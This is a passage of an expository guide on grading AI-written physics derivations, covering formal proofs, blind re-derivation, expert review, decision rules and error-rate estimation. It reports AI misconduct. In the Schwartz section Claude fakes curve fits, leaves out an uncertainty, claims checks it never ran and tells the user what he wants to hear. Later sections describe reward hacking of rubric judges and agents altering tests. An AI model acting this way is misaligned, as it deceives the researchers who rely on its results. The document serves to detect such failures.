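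Lean is most useful now for exact claims about well-defined mathematical objects, such as bounds on a potential, identities between matrices, or a formula that must hold for every n. The gluon formula would be a good candidate because it solves the Berends–Giele recursion. A physicist could compare a formal definition of that recursion with the published one in an afternoon, and Lean's kernel could then check the proof that the formula holds for any number of gluons.

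## Independent re-derivation and expert review

Few physics derivations are ready for a theorem prover. For the rest, a grader can ask someone else to derive the result again or ask a specialist to read the derivation closely. Either approach fails if that person makes the same mistake as the AI.

### Deriving the result a second time

In a re-derivation, a second solver, who can be a physicist or another AI model, works from the claim sheet without seeing the first solution or its result. Hiding the result keeps the second solver from adjusting a factor to match it, as in Version 4 of the decay. The second solver should also use a different method if possible, because repeating the same steps makes the same errors more likely.

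The original derivation of the scalar decay uses an amplitude and a relativistic phase-space formula. A second solver could instead put the particles in a box of volume V and apply Fermi's golden rule, a standard formula of quantum mechanics:

Γ = 2π|T|²ρ

Here T measures how strongly the interaction connects the Φ to one particular pair of φ, and ρ is the number of final states per unit of energy. For the interaction −μΦφφ, |T|² = 2μ²/(M³V). Counting the pairs of opposite momenta that fit in the box gives ρ = VpM/(16π²). The volume cancels, so

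Γ = μ²p/(4πM²)

With p = Mβ/2, this is again μ²β/(8πM).

A misremembered phase-space formula would not affect this second route. But both routes take the coupling from the same claim sheet, and a solver who counts every final state twice will get Version 1 by either route.

If the two results differ, the grader can compare the required parts on the claim sheet one at a time. Version 1 and the box calculation agree on the momentum and interaction strength, but their numbers of final states differ by a factor of 2, so a specialist has to rule only on that step. This is better than adding a third solver and taking a majority vote, since two of the three may have made the same mistake.

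### What agreement is worth

Suppose two solvers each get 20% of problems wrong. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 20% of 20%, or 4%, of the problems. Two wrong answers can differ, so they agree on a wrong answer at most 4% of the time. If they always make the same errors, this rises to 20%.

The table shows the worst case, in which two wrong answers always match.

| Second solver's error rate when the first is wrong | Agree, right | Agree, wrong | Disagree | Share of agreements that are wrong |
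|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (independent) | 64% | 4% | 32% | 6% |
| 50% | 70% | 10% | 20% | 13% |
| 100% (all errors shared) | 80% | 20% | 0% | 20% |

In the last row, the second derivation adds nothing, because a single solver is also wrong 20% of the time. The two solvers never disagree, which could easily give the grader false confidence.

Agreement between solvers is much weaker evidence of correctness on a hard open problem. If each solver is wrong 80% of the time, two independent solvers are both right on 4% of problems and both wrong on 64%. If one in ten of those wrong pairs matched, the solvers would agree on a wrong answer 6.4% of the time, more often than on a right one. Such matches are plausible in physics because many mistakes are sign errors or factors of 2.

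### How often models share errors

The First Proof project, which tests AI systems on research problems whose solutions the contributors have not yet published, gives some evidence from mathematics. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports how four systems did on ten such problems. Two of them, OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and a UCLA program that makes many calls to the same model, passed on the same five problems and failed on the other five. If each had failed on a random half, they would have failed together on about a quarter of the problems instead of half.

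Systems can fail the same problem without making the same mistake, because some problems were harder for every system. On one problem, though, both systems made very similar mistakes. The problem asks for which probabilities p a certain inequality about weighted random sums always holds. Both systems relied on a similar pair of lemmas to cover every p up to 1/3, and both cited papers that do not contain them. The referees found a counterexample to one of the UCLA program's lemmas. A third system, also built mainly on GPT-5.5 Pro, avoided these lemmas and proved a more limited result that passed. Systems built on the same model are therefore more likely to make the same error, but they don't always do so.

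Models from different companies can share errors too, as in the earlier case where five AI markers from five companies all gave full marks to the same wrong physics answers. Woodward, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory*, nevertheless relied on agreement between two companies' models to vet their training problems. Google's Gemini wrote each problem with a solution, and OpenAI's GPT-5 then attempted the problem. The researchers kept it only if the numerical answers matched.

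| Set | Problems before GPT-5's check | Attempts allowed | Problems kept | Discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1,350 | 1 | 1,106 | 18% |
| Medium | 1,441 | 1 | 1,092 | 24% |
| Hard | 908 | 3 | 631 | 31% |

The check cost about $1,000, or 27 cents per problem. Woodward and colleagues describe the consensus as a stand-in for the truth, "assuming coincident errors are rare". In early tests, fewer than 5% of the problems from Gemini 2.5 Pro were ambiguous or had a wrong solution. If that share applied to the easy set, at most 68 of its 1,350 problems were faulty. About 7 of those would have passed the check if GPT-5 repeated a tenth of the errors, or 34 if it repeated half. A training set can tolerate either number, as well as the loss of the many sound problems among the 244 discarded. But someone grading a single open problem can't discard it when the solvers disagree.

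The rule for the hard set makes shared errors more likely to go undetected, because one match in three attempts is enough. If GPT-5 had a 10% chance of repeating a wrong answer on each attempt, it would have a 27% chance of doing so at least once. GPT-5 also supplied two of the three quality ratings for these problems, so the two stages of vetting were not fully independent.

Consensus among models also missed a few problems whose stated conventions revealed much of the solution, because their answers were correct and the models agreed on them. When Woodward and colleagues corrected these problems, a model's score on the validation set fell from about 60% to 54%.

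### Matthew Schwartz's project with Claude

In the last two weeks of December 2025, the Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz guided Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 through a research calculation. He chose a project that suited a second-year graduate student and that he was confident he could do himself. The task was to correct the predicted distribution of the C-parameter, a number that describes the shape of the spray of particles produced when electrons and positrons collide. The usual approximations give nonsense at a kink in this distribution called the Sudakov shoulder. The correction there used resummation, which adds up the most important terms from every order of the approximation.

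All the leading models failed when Schwartz asked for the whole paper in one prompt, so he had Claude work through a plan of 102 smaller tasks. He gave only text instructions, without editing files or pasting in his own calculations. After three days, Claude had finished 65 tasks and written a 20-page draft. The draft soon looked professional, and its curves matched the simulations.

On close reading, Schwartz found that Claude had adjusted parameters to make the curves match instead of looking for the errors. Later he asked for a plot with an error band that combined three sources of uncertainty. Claude left one out because it seemed too large, then altered the curve to make it smoother. The correct plot in the final paper looks similar to the faked one, so a reader could not have detected the problem from the plot alone.

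Claude also reported checks it had not carried out. When asked to confirm that its formulas agreed with simpler known calculations, it produced "verification" documents containing coefficients that were not in the paper. When it found an error, it tended to stop looking, so Schwartz had to repeat the request until it found nothing new. If he pressed it for long enough, it would give the answer he seemed to want, so a grader who asks a solver to reconsider should avoid hinting at the expected result.

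The most serious error was in the factorisation formula, which splits the calculation into simpler parts for different kinds of radiation. Every later result depended on this formula. Claude had copied it from a different physical system without adapting it, and Schwartz did not notice the error at first because the formula looked natural. He needed hours to confirm the formula was wrong, but correcting it took only a short prompt telling Claude which part to derive again from first principles.

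Schwartz also had to tell Claude which standard cross-checks to do. One was renormalisation group invariance, which means the prediction must not depend on an arbitrary energy scale used in the calculation. Another was the fixed-order limit, in which the resummed result must match the ordinary calculation to the order where both apply. Each check exposed bugs in the equations or the code. Once Schwartz had named a check, Claude finished it in about five minutes.

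For the final review, Claude wrote out every calculation in detail, and Schwartz had GPT and Gemini check them. The models caught some of one another's errors, and GPT solved an integral that Claude could not. Schwartz took agreement among all three as a good sign, but he still found a few places where all three had missed terms. For example, none of them could correctly apply MS-bar subtraction, a standard rule for removing infinities, and a stray log(4π) remained. He does not say how often the models agreed on something wrong. GPT and Gemini were checking Claude's written work, so this was not a blind re-derivation.

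The project produced 110 drafts and, on 5 January 2026, a paper with a new factorisation theorem. Schwartz estimates that the work would have taken him three to five months without AI. Anthropic has since released much stronger models. Kagan-Kans reports that in October 2026 a physicist said Claude Opus 5.5 had reproduced the core of his PhD thesis in 10 hours, when the original work had taken a year and 500 pages of hand calculations. The faults Schwartz found may therefore be rarer now, but reproducing a known thesis does not test whether a model reports its own checks honestly.

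### How to organise an expert review

Schwartz's project depended on one expert who knew what to look for. A more formal review needs several experts, as First Proof shows. Its founding paper, *First Proof* (2026), set no formal grading scheme for the first batch in February 2026. According to the Harvard Mathematics Department, some of the AI solutions were nearly impossible to vet. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that OpenAI was confident in one of its own proofs until experts found it incorrect.

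Reviewers should specialise in the derivation's subfield. To find such specialists for their second batch, Abouzaid and colleagues asked the problems' authors to suggest names, and recruited 30 referees, three for each problem. In one proof about random processes, the solution cited a theorem that holds "almost everywhere" but used it as if it held everywhere. Abouzaid and colleagues say that a non-expert would have trouble isolating this error. Reviewers should also have no stake in the result. *ProofCouncil* (2026) describes an AI system that attempted an open problem submitted by one of its developers, so three outside experts examined the solution.

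**Separate first readings** prevent one reviewer's opinion from influencing another's. In First Proof, two or three referees read each solution, which was labeled with a random animal name to hide which system wrote it. The referees could ask one another to clarify the mathematics but had to reach their own judgments. *OpenProblemBench* (2026) applies a similar rule to four AI reviewers, who must not fill in a missing lemma or adopt another reviewer's conclusion.

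Separate readings also let the grader estimate how many errors both reviewers missed. Suppose one reviewer finds six errors and the other finds five, with three in common. The second reviewer found half of the errors the first one found, so if they searched independently, the second probably found about half of all the errors. That puts the total at about ten, and since they found eight between them, they missed about two. If some errors are hard for everyone to find, the number missed is higher.

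Reviewers should check **the most important steps** first. The First Proof referees often found solutions that worked out the routine parts in meticulous detail but glossed over the hardest step. One solution easily deduced the answer from a theorem it attributed to an earlier paper by the problem's author. The paper contains no such theorem, and the invented one was essentially the problem itself. Reviewers should look up any cited result that the argument relies on heavily. In Schwartz's project, the first thing to check would have been the factorisation formula, and in the scalar decay it would be the number of final states.

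The verdict also needs a clear scale. First Proof used four grades: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions and reject. An error counted as minor if the referee would trust a knowledgeable mathematician to fix it and would not need to check the correction. In physics, a formula that is wrong by a factor of 2 could pass under this rule, because the correction may be easy. A physics reviewer should therefore record separately whether the final formula is right and whether the derivation supports it.

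The review record should contain each reviewer's verdict, the steps they checked, the time they spent and any disagreement. It should also distinguish a rejection from a missing review. *Viva La Vida* (2026) describes a panel of three AI models in which two rejected a proof and the third returned a software error. The program stored the error as a rejection, so the result looked unanimous.

Of the 39 solutions in the second batch, 17 passed with at most minor revisions, three needed major revisions and 19 failed. Seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) later built a test for automatic proof checkers from these reviews. Excluding solutions from the system with the most errors left 29, and the referees agreed on 16 of them. Some disagreements may have been only about whether a correct proof needed minor revisions.

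The scoring of the third batch, in October 2026, discouraged weak submissions. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a wrong proof could receive a negative score, while a blank or an admitted partial result received zero for correctness. Scores ran from −1 to 1, and 0.5 or more counted as correct. If a wrong proof scores −1 and a correct one scores 1, submitting a proof raises the expected score only if the proof is more likely to be right than wrong.

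*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten problems, GPT-6 Astra seven, and the other three systems four, three and none. The system that solved three declined to submit solutions to five other problems. Each submission went to two or three referees, so declining spared them at least ten readings. The problems and scoring both changed between batches, so these numbers don't measure progress since June.

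### Reviewers who know the question

Even a well-matched reviewer may have thought about the problem for only a few hours. In a shadow evaluation, an AI agent works on the central question of an unpublished paper, and the paper's authors grade its work. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes shadow evaluations based on two machine learning papers. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question, plus computing time for experiments.

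The authors rejected both of the agent's papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agent had done the engineering without help, but it abandoned promising ideas after small experiments and drew overly broad conclusions. One author objected that a few failed signals could not show that no useful signal existed. A second run on one question, using GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in similar ways.

AI reviewers had raised many of the same objections, but mixed them with minor complaints, and the agent gave both similar weight. It also gave too much weight to the most lenient reviewing tool, which had recommended accepting early drafts. The agent's own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. Since both papers were poor, this does not show whether that reviewer could have recognised a good one.

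A physicist with an unpublished derivation could run the same kind of test. They would know where the difficult steps were, but they might favour their own method. In this study, the reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge both sources of bias. Two papers are far too few to estimate an error rate.

### How Parisi and Zamponi checked their proof

Giorgio Parisi and Francesco Zamponi also judged AI work on a question they knew well. Jamming is the transition at which a random packing of spheres becomes rigid. In 2014 they and three colleagues described it with three exponents, a, b and c. The numerical values a = 0.29213 and b = 0.70787 add up to 1, but the group could not prove that a + b = 1 exactly. *A proof of an identity for the critical exponents of jamming* (Parisi and Zamponi, 2026) presents a proof that came mostly from Claude Opus 4.7.

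They began with the numbers. Claude first wrote a program to solve the equations and confirm the relation to high precision, and only then did they ask for a proof. The conversation took 40 prompts. The central step is the identity

c(D − 2N) = (1 − a − b)K

where D, N and K are integrals of functions from the theory. The 2014 paper had already shown that D = 2N, so the left side is zero. Therefore a + b = 1, unless K is also zero.

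The proof depends on showing that K is not zero. K is the integral of p₁f(1 − f), where p₁ is positive, so K is positive if f stays between 0 and 1 and is not always exactly 0 or 1. A short argument shows that f never exceeds 1. A similar argument fails to show that f never falls below 0, because the equation also has solutions in which f becomes negative. Parisi and Zamponi therefore use an equation from the fuller theory to select the physical solution. A reviewer with little time should start with this step.

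The identity can also be checked numerically at other values of c, where it still holds but D and 2N differ and a + b is not 1. This would test the algebra without assuming the result.

Parisi and Zamponi checked the proof carefully and found inconsistencies in an early version, which Claude corrected when they pointed them out. They edited the text, removed obscure passages that the proof did not need, and published the full conversations. They also list their assumptions, including that the solution described by the theory exists. Their result agrees with a separate prediction based on the mechanical stability of packings. Most open problems have neither such a prediction nor precise numbers to aim for.

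Independent proofs can provide further support for a result. *The Mézard-Parisi formula* (2026) proves a formula for certain models of randomly interacting spins. ChatGPT Astra found the proof, and the paper's author read, checked and rewrote it. A few days after Astra found it, OpenAI released another proof that appears to use a different approach. Both set out to prove the same formula, so reaching it is no evidence that either argument is sound, but two different arguments are less likely to share a gap than two similar ones.

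### Cost, volume and experts' own errors

Reviewing a derivation can take far more effort than producing one. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro wrote its ten solutions for the second First Proof batch for $117 in total. The 30 referees met for two days to read 39 solutions. If all of them worked both days, each solution took an average of about one and a half days of expert time. The mathematician Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, told Scientific American that grading an AI solution is "kind of a painful, thankless task". Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers because each review took days.

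The same imbalance is straining ordinary peer review. Kirgis and colleagues note that submissions to AI conferences have grown exponentially and that many papers go to reviewers who are not experts on the topic. NeurIPS, a leading conference, does not expect its reviewers to verify every line. In both 2014 and 2021, it had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Physics faces a similar problem. Kagan-Kans describes an explosion of new papers written with AI.

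Experts also make mistakes in their own work, as the faulty solutions in TheoPhysEval and the Yale audit showed. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) cites another case from FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems written by mathematicians. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review by its publisher, Epoch AI, flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A human review had not yet taken place, so some flags may have been false alarms.

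Planted errors can measure the error rates of both expert reviewers and model judges. Reviewing them takes expert time, but one or two faulty derivations per reviewer would provide many data points across a large review. Reviewers should know in advance that the set may contain planted errors, but not which derivations have them.

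## Combining the checks into a verdict

When there is a reference answer, SCALAR passes a derivation if its result matches and its scores meet two thresholds. Without a reference, the grader can only record which conditions the result satisfies, which it violates and which nobody has tested. Physicists already accept some results on this basis. One is Seiberg duality, the claim that two different gauge theories (the type of theory that describes photons and gluons) behave identically at low energies. According to *DualityCert* (2026), the original evidence for it consisted of consistency checks, and no known proof assistant contains a formal version of the statement. The paper presents a program that applies such checks automatically.

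A record like this is weaker than a match, because a wrong formula can satisfy the same conditions.

### Every check on the four faulty decays

The table compares the four faulty versions of the decay derivation with the checks from earlier sections. It assumes that the grader runs each check properly. For example, the line-by-line test uses random masses instead of M = 1, and the second solver in the blind re-derivation counts the final states correctly.

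| Check | Version 1: no 1/2 for identical particles | Version 2: M² for M | Version 3: m² for 4m² | Version 4: unexplained factor of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dimensions | Missed | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| Zero rate at M = 2m | Missed | Missed | Caught | Missed |
| Same rate for μ and −μ; real and positive | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Massless limit from a reliable source | Caught | Caught | Missed | Missed |
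| Optical theorem | Caught | Caught | Caught | Missed |
| Two real fields against one complex field | Caught | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Algebra, line by line | Missed | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Faithfulness | Missed | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| Blind re-derivation | Caught | Caught | Caught | Missed |
| Formal proof with Ω = 2π | Caught | Caught | Caught | Caught |

Only the formal proof catches all four, and it does so because someone has already settled Ω, the doubtful step. The quick tests of the final formula in the first three rows together catch only Versions 2 and 3.

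Among the other checks, the line-by-line algebra and the optical theorem make the best pair. The algebra check catches the error in the steps of Version 4, and the optical theorem catches the wrong overall factor in Version 1. Both catch Versions 2 and 3, so a mistake in running one check would not let those two through. Replacing the optical theorem with the comparison of real and complex fields takes less work and still catches all four versions, but each version is then caught by only one check.

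None of these checks would reveal a mistake in the claim sheet. If the physicist who posed the problem meant the coupling to be μ/2, a correct derivation for −μΦφφ would pass every check but answer the wrong question. This kind of mismatch was common when Feng, Trinh and colleagues ran a Google DeepMind agent on 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and listed as open on a website (*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, 2026). Human graders found 63 technically correct solutions, but 50 of them solved a version of the problem that Erdős had not intended, often a trivial one.

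### Why the results should not be added up

Suppose a grader gives one point per check. Version 1 passes the checks on dimensions, threshold, sign of μ, positivity, line-by-line algebra and faithfulness, so it scores six out of six. If the grader adds the optical theorem, which Version 1 violates, the score becomes six out of seven, or 86%. That is more than the 80% SCALAR requires, but the rate is wrong however many other checks it passes, because every correct rate satisfies the optical theorem.

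Adding process scores makes this worse, because Version 1 can get full marks on all five of SCALAR's process criteria. Good scores also can't replace a missing test. If nobody has tested the overall factor, the derivation could be wrong by a factor of 2 no matter how well the solver explains it.

Before counting a failed check against a derivation, the grader should make sure the failure wasn't caused by a limit that doesn't apply, as with the gluon amplitudes, or by software that failed to simplify a correct expression. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, built this precaution into a language-model judge for mathematical proofs. The model searches the whole proof for possible errors, then searches smaller parts of it. For each possible error, it votes 16 times on whether the error is real and serious enough to invalidate the proof. The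 proof's score is the highest number of votes for any single error, so trivial complaints don't add up.

They tested this on 94 solutions to First Proof problems, without giving the judge the answers. When they rejected a solution if any of 16 ordinary judgments went against it, they lost more than a tenth of the correct solutions. When they limited false rejections to 5%, voting on whole solutions rejected 36% of the wrong ones, while voting on individual errors rejected 58%, leaving 42% as false passes. They deliberately used a weak model, gpt-oss-120b, as the judge to imitate problems that are too hard for the judge.

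These considerations lead to a simple decision rule:

1. If the result violates a condition that every correct result must satisfy, and a second look confirms that the condition applies, the verdict is "refuted".
2. If nothing fails, and every required part on the claim sheet has passed a check that could have exposed an error in it, the verdict is "accepted".
3. In all other cases the verdict is "undecided".

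The grader should apply the rule to the result and the derivation separately. Version 4 then has an accepted result and a refuted derivation.

*Solver Agent* (2026) describes a system for theoretical physics that also withholds its answer until a reviewer approves it. The reviewer is a separate language model that checks the full solution and recalculates key quantities with its own tools.

### What a set of passes is worth

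The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that 60% of a solver's results are right, and that a right result passes all the checks 98% of the time. The other 2% allows for mistakes in running them. A wrong result has an 80% chance of passing the dimensional test, a 50% chance of passing a limiting case and a 10% chance of agreeing with a separate calculation. If these chances are independent, a wrong result passes everything with a chance of 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.04. The probability that a result is right, given that it has passed, is then

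(0.6 × 0.98) / (0.6 × 0.98 + 0.4 × 0.04) = 0.588/0.604 ≈ 0.97

Suppose the separate calculation uses the derivation's setup, such as its count of final states, and so agrees with wrong results half the time. A wrong result then has a 0.2 chance of passing all three checks, and the probability that an accepted result is correct falls to 0.588/0.668, or about 0.88. About 12% of accepted results are now wrong instead of 3%, although the same three passes are recorded.

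The starting probability matters even more:

| Chance of being right before the checks | After passing, separate calculation independent | After passing, setup shared |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 97% | 88% |
| 10% | 73% | 35% |

The bottom row is probably closer to a hard open problem.

Shared errors of this kind are common when AI agents check their own work. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) examines 249 failed attempts at finite element analysis, a method for simulating physical systems by dividing them into small pieces. In 28.5% of the failures, the agent's program and its reference calculations shared an error or an unvalidated assumption. In 70.3%, the agent treated general consistency checks as enough evidence that its numbers were right. One program passed all the agent's own tests but failed all six benchmark tests. These percentages cover only failures, so they don't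 show how often a shared setup lets a wrong result through.

### Measuring the whole procedure

A grader can replace the invented numbers with measured ones by running the procedure on problems with trusted answers and hiding the answers from everyone involved. Unlike planting errors, which tests a single judge, this tests the final verdict. The grader counts the wrong derivations that the procedure passes (false passes) and the correct ones that it refutes (false rejections). Undecided cases need their own count, because a procedure that never reached a decision would make neither kind of error.

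Seeing no false passes in 60 wrong derivations only limits the true rate of false passes to about 5% at 95% confidence, since a 5% rate would still produce none with probability 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 wrong derivations without a false pass. The derivations should also come from many problems, since 60 attempts at the same problem may all contain the same error.

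A stricter procedure passes fewer wrong derivations but rejects more sound ones, so the grader should choose the strictness on one set of problems and measure both error rates on another. Nie, Ye and colleagues did this with problems from the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students. They wanted to be 90% confident of rejecting at most 5% of sound solutions, so they chose a threshold that rejected at most one of 100 sound solutions. On other Putnam problems, their judge rejected 2 of 50 sound solutions and 45 of 58 wrong ones.

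They also give a formula for the expert time this saves. If p is the share of derivations that are right, the number an expert has to read for each right one that survives is

1 + (1 − p)(false pass rate) / [p(1 − false rejection rate)]

With the Putnam rates and p = 0.1, this comes to about three. Without the judge it would be ten.

### Whether the rates apply to open problems

Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UQ*, had to judge answers to 500 unanswered Stack Exchange questions. They tested their judges on Humanity's Last Exam, then tried the same models and prompts on 30 answered questions chosen by the same criteria as the 500. The judges' performance carried over reasonably well, but 30 questions is a small sample, and these questions differ from the 500 in that people had been able to answer them. The physics part of Humanity's Last Exam also contains many defective questions, which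 would distort any error rate measured on it.

Judges seem to accept more wrong solutions when problems are harder. With false rejections limited to 5%, Nie, Ye and colleagues' judge accepted 30% of the wrong solutions on Putnam problems and 42% on research problems from First Proof. Training the judge, partly on other Putnam problems, reduced the Putnam figure to 10% but the First Proof figure only to 38%.

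The Erdős project provides a rare error rate for AI answers to problems listed as open. The agent's own verifier passed 212 of its 700 answers. Human graders reached a definite verdict on 200 of these and found 137 (68.5%) fundamentally flawed. The agent dates from December 2025, and current ones would probably do better. The false pass rate, meaning the share of wrong answers that the verifier passed, is unknown because Feng and colleagues do not report how many of the 488 rejected answers were wrong.

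False rejections can happen on open problems too. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that another benchmark of open problems, which uses a custom checking program for each problem, removed two problems in July 2026 because their programs could miss correct solutions.

The rates from solved problems are therefore best treated as optimistic estimates for open ones. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) points out that the correctness of a physics analysis often becomes clear only in hindsight. A grader who keeps dated verdicts can score them when someone settles the problem, and gradually estimate error rates for problems that were open when graded.

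### When the solver knows the checks

The rates above also assume that the solver did not select or shape its answers to pass. If each wrong derivation has a 4% chance of passing, as in the example, a solver that makes 50 independent wrong attempts has an 87% chance (1 − 0.96⁵⁰) of producing at least one that passes. If it submits only that one, the grader does not see the failed attempts, so the report should include the number of attempts.

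This concern is realistic because choosing the best of many attempts is a standard technique. In the test by Gao and colleagues, 4 of the 11 research-level problems had no correct answer among 50 attempts. The method still returned its highest-scoring attempt for each of these problems because it could not leave a problem undecided.

Training can have a similar effect. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers, a judge scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score as the sum of true quality, the judge's biases and random noise. A model can learn to exploit the biases instead of improving its answers, a problem known as reward hacking.

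Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small model on science and medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Three stronger models then applied the same rubrics to the same answers. The share of the judge's newly awarded credit that all three rejected rose during training from 63% to 75% in science and from 39% to 65% in medicine. A common error was giving full credit to an answer that met only part of a requirement. With a stronger judge, the rejected share in science stayed between 19% and 28%.

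A better judge did not help with what the rubric left out. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Training with the better judge raised the completeness of the medical answers by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale but lowered their factual correctness by 0.85, as rated by stronger models without the rubric. The false sentence about identical particles in Version 1 earns completeness points in the same way.

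*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested leaving a random 30% or 50% of the rubric's criteria out of the score at each training step. With the full rubric, a stronger judge's score on science questions peaked at 67.5% and then fell by 21.5 points, while the score used for training stayed around 95%. Hiding half the criteria reduced the drop to 16.4 points. Neither study involved physics derivations, and the stronger judges were also language models, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over.

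The grader should keep at least one powerful check, such as the optical theorem, out of the prompt and any training data, and someone other than the solver should run it. In 12% of the failures in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, the agent changed a test or reinterpreted the result to accommodate a discrepancy. *Into the Unknown* (2026), which covers agents working on open research problems, gives a log in which all 23 checks passed as an example of lenient self-verification.

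A withheld check gives its best evidence only once. If the grader tells the solver that its calculated rate is twice what the optical theorem requires, the solver can divide by 2 without finding the mistake. The grader then needs a different check for the revised version.

### Reporting the verdict

The form below shows two cases. In the first, the grader has not yet applied any check that could reveal a wrong overall factor in Version 1. In the second, the grader has finished checking Version 4. The attempt and error counts are invented.

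| Entry | Version 1, partly checked | Version 4, fully checked |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict on the result | Undecided | Accepted |
| Verdict on the derivation | Undecided | Refuted: nothing justifies the factor of 4 |
| Checks passed | Dimensions, threshold, sign of μ, positivity, line-by-line algebra, faithfulness | Dimensions, threshold, sign of μ, positivity, optical theorem, blind re-derivation |
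| Checks failed | None | Line-by-line algebra, faithfulness |
| Untested parts | Overall factor, including the 1/2 for identical particles | None on the claim sheet |
| Known results the solver used | None | Textbook formula for the rate |
| Who ran the checks | Grader | Grader and a second solver |
| Attempts by the solver | 1 | 4 |
| Procedure's record on solved problems | 0 false passes in 60 wrong derivations; 2 false rejections in 50 right ones | Same |

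If the grader then applies the optical theorem to Version 1, both of its verdicts change to "refuted".
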